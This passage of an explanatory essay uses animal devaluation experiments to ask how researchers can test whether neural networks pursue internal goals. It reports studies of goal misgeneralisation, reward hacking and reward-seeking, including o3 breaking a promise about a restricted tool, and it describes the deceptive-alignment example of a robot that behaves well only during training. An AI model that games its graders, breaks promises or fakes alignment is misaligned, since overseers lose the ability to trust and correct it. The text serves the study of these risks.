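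Predicting a trained network from its training objective is a similar gamble. It should work well on the training distribution, where training has corrected the most costly mistakes. In a new situation, the network may follow a rule that training never had reason to correct. (If it then competently pursues the wrong goal, AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.)

### Different limits

Some inferences that are reasonable for people and animals fail for networks, even when both do equally well. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that limits on time, computation and communication shape human intelligence. People have one lifetime to learn in and one brain to learn with, and they can't copy someone else's knowledge directly into their own heads.

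These limits help psychologists rule out mechanisms. A grandmaster can't have studied billions of evaluated moves, so a grandmaster's skill in unfamiliar positions is good evidence of an efficient way of learning or thinking about chess. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network on 15.3 billion evaluations. At one per second, a person would need 485 years to study them all. The network's skill is therefore much weaker evidence that it thinks ahead.

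Mistakes also need different explanations in people and neural networks. Forgetting can explain why people are sensitive to the order of examples, but it is a less natural explanation for the same sensitivity in a language model, which still has all the examples in its input.

Networks also make mistakes that people don't. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues argued that training language models to predict the next word still affected their behaviour when people used them for other tasks. One of their examples was GPT-4's trouble with counting 29 letters. A psychologist who assumed that GPT-4 counted like a person would not have predicted this error, though GPT-4's errors are a poor guide to what current models can do.

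Ku and colleagues' case for applying the tools of cognitive science to AI still holds despite these differences, because the problem a system had to solve need not be one that humans face. But the list of mechanisms that psychologists consider plausible for people doesn't carry over to AI.

### Tests in the training data

Most people who try the Wason card puzzle in an experiment have never seen it before. A language model has probably read the puzzle, the correct answer and an explanation of why people get it wrong. If it chooses the correct cards, it may have worked out which ones could disprove the rule, or it may be repeating what it read. Researchers therefore can't treat a model's correct answer to a famous test as evidence of reasoning, though they might treat a person's answer that way.

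Yetman describes a stalemate between people who think success on cognitive tests proves that language models have cognitive abilities and people who think the models are little more than look-up tables with some randomness. New versions of a test help resolve this if they change the test's structure and not only its wording. A model that has learned the pattern of the answer to a puzzle about vowels and numbers could still solve the same puzzle reworded with drinks and ages.

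### Response times

People often need longer to plan than to follow a habit, so time pressure can reveal habits they would otherwise suppress. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded out of habit when they had to answer very quickly but pursued the goal when they had more time.

A standard language model uses the same number of layers for every token, so the time it takes to produce a token doesn't show whether it planned. Researchers can still vary the amount of computation, for example by allowing or forbidding written reasoning, or by making an agent wait, as in the Sokoban experiments. However, extra computation can also help a network that doesn't plan.

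### Rewards and needs

A rat trained with food continues to get food after training. A neural network may never receive its reward as an input, and after training there is usually no reward at all.

When food stops coming, rats gradually stop pressing the lever, so a rat that continues for a long time reveals something about what it has learned. A network with fixed weights and no memory will continue forever without reward, whatever kind of process produces its behaviour, so its persistence is not evidence that it lacks a goal. To test for a goal, researchers should change the value of something the network can observe, such as a flag or a piece of fruit.

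Most neural networks have no bodily needs, so researchers can't test them by feeding them until they are full. The agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained in ForageWorld are a partial exception. They have simulated hunger, thirst and fatigue, and training rewards them for keeping their food, water, energy and health above half of the maximum. A researcher could set an agent's food level to full and see whether it stops looking for food.

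But changing these agents' hunger would be a weak test of whether they have a goal. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) points out that hunger can count as part of the environment if we draw the agent's boundary differently. For these agents, hunger is another number in the input, and they met many levels of it in training, so a rule such as "if food is high, look for water" would be enough to pass. The devaluation test is informative about rats because the food acquires a value they never experienced while learning to press the lever.

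### Words about goals, and several characters

People's wants usually have some influence on what they say they want, so human self-reports are useful, if imperfect, evidence. Language models learn to talk about wants from text by people who had them, and developers then train the models further in how to describe themselves. A model could therefore write "I want to help you" whether or not anything inside it works as a goal. A model's description of itself can also differ from the process it describes. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it gave the textbook method, but it had computed the sum differently.

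When researchers test a language model, it is also less clear whose goal they have found. A rat may be hungry one day and full the next, but its choices on both days belong to the same animal. A language model can write a dialogue in which a miser hoards money and a philanthropist gives it away, and each character's choices can be consistent. Someone who read only the miser's lines might conclude that the network values money. To attribute an objective to the network as a whole, researchers would need to find it across many characters and prompts. An objective that belongs to only one character can still matter if that character is the one people use.

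### Perfect copies

Neural networks have a great advantage over animals as experimental subjects. Researchers can copy a network, record all its internal activity and alter any part of it, and no animal experiment allows all three.

Adams and Dickinson needed a control group because researchers can't make a rat dislike a food and then test the same rat as if they hadn't. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), each mouse took the test twice, once after filling up on the flavour it had earned and once after filling up on a different one. This avoids comparing different mice, but the first test could still affect the second. Researchers can copy a network and give each copy a different treatment, and the copies will be identical in every other way.

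Researchers can also save copies of a network throughout training. To find out when a rat's behaviour becomes a habit, they have to train separate groups for different lengths of time or test the same rats repeatedly. With a network, they can test each saved stage of a single training run. They can also fix the weights during the test, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues did, so that the network can't learn by changing them, though a network with a memory may still learn from what it observes.

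### A devaluation test for a network

Suppose a network controls an agent that can go through one of two doors. In training, there is always an apple behind the left door and a pear behind the right, and both fruits earn one point. Sometimes only one door opens, so the network gets experience of both. A devaluation test could then go as follows:

1. Take two copies of the network from the same stage of training.
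2. Train both briefly in a separate room that contains fruit but no doors. Apples now cost the first copy a point, and pears cost the second copy a point.
3. Check that each copy avoids the bad fruit in that room, and in other places without the doors.
4. Fix the weights and return both copies to the doors. End each trial as soon as the agent goes through one, so that it never sees the fruit.

The check in step 3 is there because of what happened with the students, some of whom still liked the outcome that was supposed to have lost its value. It should include other places because the network might learn only to avoid apples in one particular room. The possible results are:

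| Choices at the doors | What this would show |
|---|---|
| Each copy avoids the door to its bad fruit | The choice depends on what is behind the door, so it isn't a fixed habit |
| Neither copy changes, although both avoid the bad fruit elsewhere | The choice doesn't use the fruit's new value, as expected of a habit |
| Neither copy changes, and they still take the bad fruit elsewhere | Nothing about goals, because the devaluation failed |
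| Both copies change in the same way | The extra training affected the network's behaviour in general |

If both copies changed at an earlier stage of training but neither did at a late one, this would be the network's equivalent of a rat forming a habit.

The first result would be good evidence that the network uses information about outcomes, but it wouldn't show that the network searches. The left door might activate the network's representation of an apple, and a low value for apples might then make the network less likely to choose that door, without it ever comparing the two outcomes. It also matters that fruit never changed value in the original training. If it had, the network could have learned a rule such as "after a bad apple, go right", much like the four-entry table.

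A harder version would also change where the fruit is. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) suggests that the ability to combine a goal with new knowledge may be the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start stretching after learning that it helps. After apples have become bad, the researchers could let the agent see through a window that the apple is now on the right. If the network combines the two facts, it should go left, whereas a network that has merely learned to avoid the left door will go right. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network may never have learned to use windows. The researchers should therefore first check that it can use one to find something else.

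Researchers could then look for the internal activity that represents how good an apple is, and reduce it in a copy that has had no extra training. If the agent switches to the right-hand door, the value of the apple helps cause its choice. This would be stronger evidence than the behavioural test alone, because the edit changes the value directly, without training that could teach the network a new habit.

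A language model may have read about devaluation experiments, so its version of the test would need invented objects in place of fruit. One document could mention that an object has become worthless and another could mention where it is, so that the model has to combine the two facts. Telling the model directly to avoid the object would test only whether it follows instructions. If it avoids the object only when it can write out its reasoning, it resembles the people who fell back on habit under time pressure. If it avoids the object as one character but not as another, researchers would learn about the characters' goals but not whether the network has a goal of its own.

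## Does it matter for new situations whether the objective is explicit?

Once an AI system is in use, it meets situations that weren't in its training or tests. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system with an internal objective can fail especially dangerously in these situations. It calculates its actions from that objective, so it can still find effective ways to achieve it, even if the objective isn't the one its developers intended.

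One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose internal objective is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor, so the robot scores well. In use, it finds that the soil in a potted plant is a richer source and vacuums that instead. A second robot might instead follow fixed rules, such as "drive towards dust" and "turn away from obstacles". If there is dust behind a glass door, this robot may drive forward and turn away until its battery runs out. It also fails, but its rules would not lead it to vacuum the plant's soil.

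This contrast is plausible but not guaranteed to hold. Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

### Competent failure without search

Demski argues that a powerful controller could do harm without ever comparing options, which suggests that search isn't necessary for harm. A controller can even adapt to new places. Suppose training leaves a network with the rule "usually choose the slot machine whose display has shown the biggest payouts lately, and occasionally try another". The network makes no plans, but it would do well in a casino it had never visited. If one machine's display exaggerated its payouts, the same rule would lead the network to choose that machine again and again and lose money.

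Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, leave the mechanism out of their definition altogether. By their definition, a model's goal misgeneralises if three things are true in a new situation:

- The model has the abilities needed for the intended goal, in the sense that a little extra training would be enough for it to succeed.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
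- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The model doesn't have to represent the other goal or search for ways to achieve it.

In one example, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though its input included the penalties it was getting. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The same network failed competently after one change and incoherently after another, so a single failure of either kind is weak evidence about what is inside the network.

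In another case, researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" This fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but a simple habit picked up from the examples would explain it equally well. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their cases to produce this kind of failure, so the cases show that it can happen but not how often.

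### Running past the coin

In the best-known case, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and made their way skilfully to the end of the level.

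Such agents still get many coins by accident, because the coin is often in their path. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate of 59% is therefore very weak evidence that the agent was trying to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

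A program that searched for a route to the end of the level would run past the coin, and so would a rule such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way". We can't distinguish between them by moving the coin, because neither depends on where the coin is.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level or just to go right. They built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, which is strong evidence that the wall was not its goal. But a search program that tried to get as far right as possible would do the same, so the result doesn't show what mechanism produced the behaviour.

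The training method also produces a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin there made no clear difference. An agent that chose its moves by these estimates would have stopped at the wall. A researcher who found the critic and assumed it was the agent's objective would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

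We also couldn't work out which wrong goal a system had learned just from knowing that it searches. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Some built-in bias of the network or the training method presumably favoured colour over shape, and such a bias could affect a learned rule as easily as the objective of a search.

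### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the inside of a network that fails in a similar way. The network was trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top right.

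The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice depends partly on the layout of the maze. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. We wouldn't expect this from an efficient route planner, since the mouse can't walk through walls. The network seems more likely to steer the mouse to the cheese when the straight-line distance is short.

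A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these channels track the cheese. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This is good evidence that the channels affect behaviour mainly by recording where the cheese is.

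Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze, but this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

This network therefore has something like a partial goal, which researchers can find and edit. The top right corner also attracts the mouse, and the layout of the maze affects which attraction is stronger. The experiments don't show that the network compares routes. A system with two attractions that vary with its surroundings could be competent without search, and its behaviour in a new maze could be harder to predict than that of a planner with a single objective.

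### Does training with reward make a system seek reward?

The coin and the corner went together with reward only because of how the researchers built the training levels, whereas pursuing reward itself would work in any training environment. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that even a capable system need not learn to pursue reward. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Turner discusses, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens habits such as picking up rubbish when it comes into view. If the robot later learns that a person gives the reward by pressing a button, it has no obvious reason to start pressing the button itself, because its decisions have always been about rubbish.

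One objection is that training selects systems for getting a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only way to earn reward is to reach a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but that isn't most people's overriding aim.

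Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A system can meet this definition without searching or explicitly representing reward, so this dispute isn't about search.

In the discussion of the essay, a critic replied that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score better than trying to do the task. Suppose that in 5% of tasks a grader rewards only a wrong answer that looks convincing. A model that always does the task properly earns the reward 95% of the time, while a model that aims at reward could earn it every time. Training should favour the second model, which is a good reason to expect some pressure towards seeking reward. But a third model could also earn the reward every time by doing most tasks properly and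 using a few learned tricks on the rest.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models, which the 2022 essay did not analyse in detail. The text they are trained on before reinforcement learning discusses rewards and graders, so they may already reason about them in ways that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner later accepted this and came to think that direct pursuit of reward was more likely than it had seemed in 2022. However, Turner warns in a follow-up essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that written reasoning about reward is ambiguous. When a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", the first phrase may simply mean "to do well".

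### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested language models in four training environments with loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. But this doesn't show that they pursue reward in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model might learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about what earns reward.

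They tested for the more general tendency by changing what models believe about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy read that graders reward programs with "list comprehensions" and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers "for-loops". (These are two ways to write the same instructions.) The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

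$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here *f* is the use of list comprehensions and ¬*f* is the use of for-loops. The first term is how often a model uses list comprehensions when it believes the grader (*G*) prefers them and the developer (*D*) doesn't. The second is how often it uses them when it believes the reverse. A model that always does what the grader prefers has a gap of 100 percentage points, and a model that ignores both *G* and *D* has a gap of zero. The method resembles the devaluation test for rats.

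Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't complete its task without the tool. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

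| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards completing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. For a model trained to exploit flaws in its grading, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original version. They trained three other models, each to please a different one of the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which one each model favoured.

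This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a fairly general tendency to do what the grader rewards, rather than only habits tied to particular tasks, since the same tendency appeared in both coding style and honesty. But the evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models.

It also doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim that training won't produce systems that mainly try to increase the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The late o3 model seems to do what it predicts its grader will prefer, which doesn't require tampering. It doesn't require search either, since a rule such as "work out what the grader prefers and do that" would be enough.

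### Tests that would separate the accounts

For CoinRun, the two accounts agree about what happens when the coin moves, but they disagree about other changes:

| Change to the level | Search for a route to the end | Rule: "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| The coin moves | Agent runs past it | Agent runs past it |
| The only way to the end starts by going left | Agent turns back and goes round | Agent gets stuck |
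| A lift on the left goes straight to the end | Agent takes the lift, if it knows what lifts do | Agent ignores the lift |

In the small grid, if we block the cell just below the top right corner and start the agent in the bottom left, the wall rule gets stuck in the bottom right, while the search for the corner finds a way round. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* describes a case where the standard agent stayed stuck, while an agent trained by a different method turned back for the coin. The standard agent's behaviour fits a "go right" rule better than a search, but this is only one example, and a search that looked just a few steps ahead could get stuck too. A larger set of rules could also pass any one of these tests, so researchers would need to test agents on many different detours to make a strong case for search.

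An internal objective matters most in what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training only to protect a different objective. In their example, training rewards a robot for going to corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds, of which only the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it never goes there again, but if it goes to A in both training rounds, it can go to B in the other three. To work this out, the robot needs an objective that extends beyond training, and it must know which behaviour is rewarded and expect training to end. A robot that had only learned the habit of going to A would keep going there after training.

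We can't tell from the o3 results whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3's reasoning rejects the view that the model was just seeking reward in the current task, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

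Researchers could investigate this by convincing a model that a grader will score its answer but that nobody will use the score to train it or decide whether to release it. A model that pursues high scores for their own sake should still try to give the answer the grader rewards, while one that pursues them only to avoid being changed would have no reason to. If the model behaved as before, it might be pursuing the score or acting out of habit. Reversing its beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, would help to distinguish between these two explanations.
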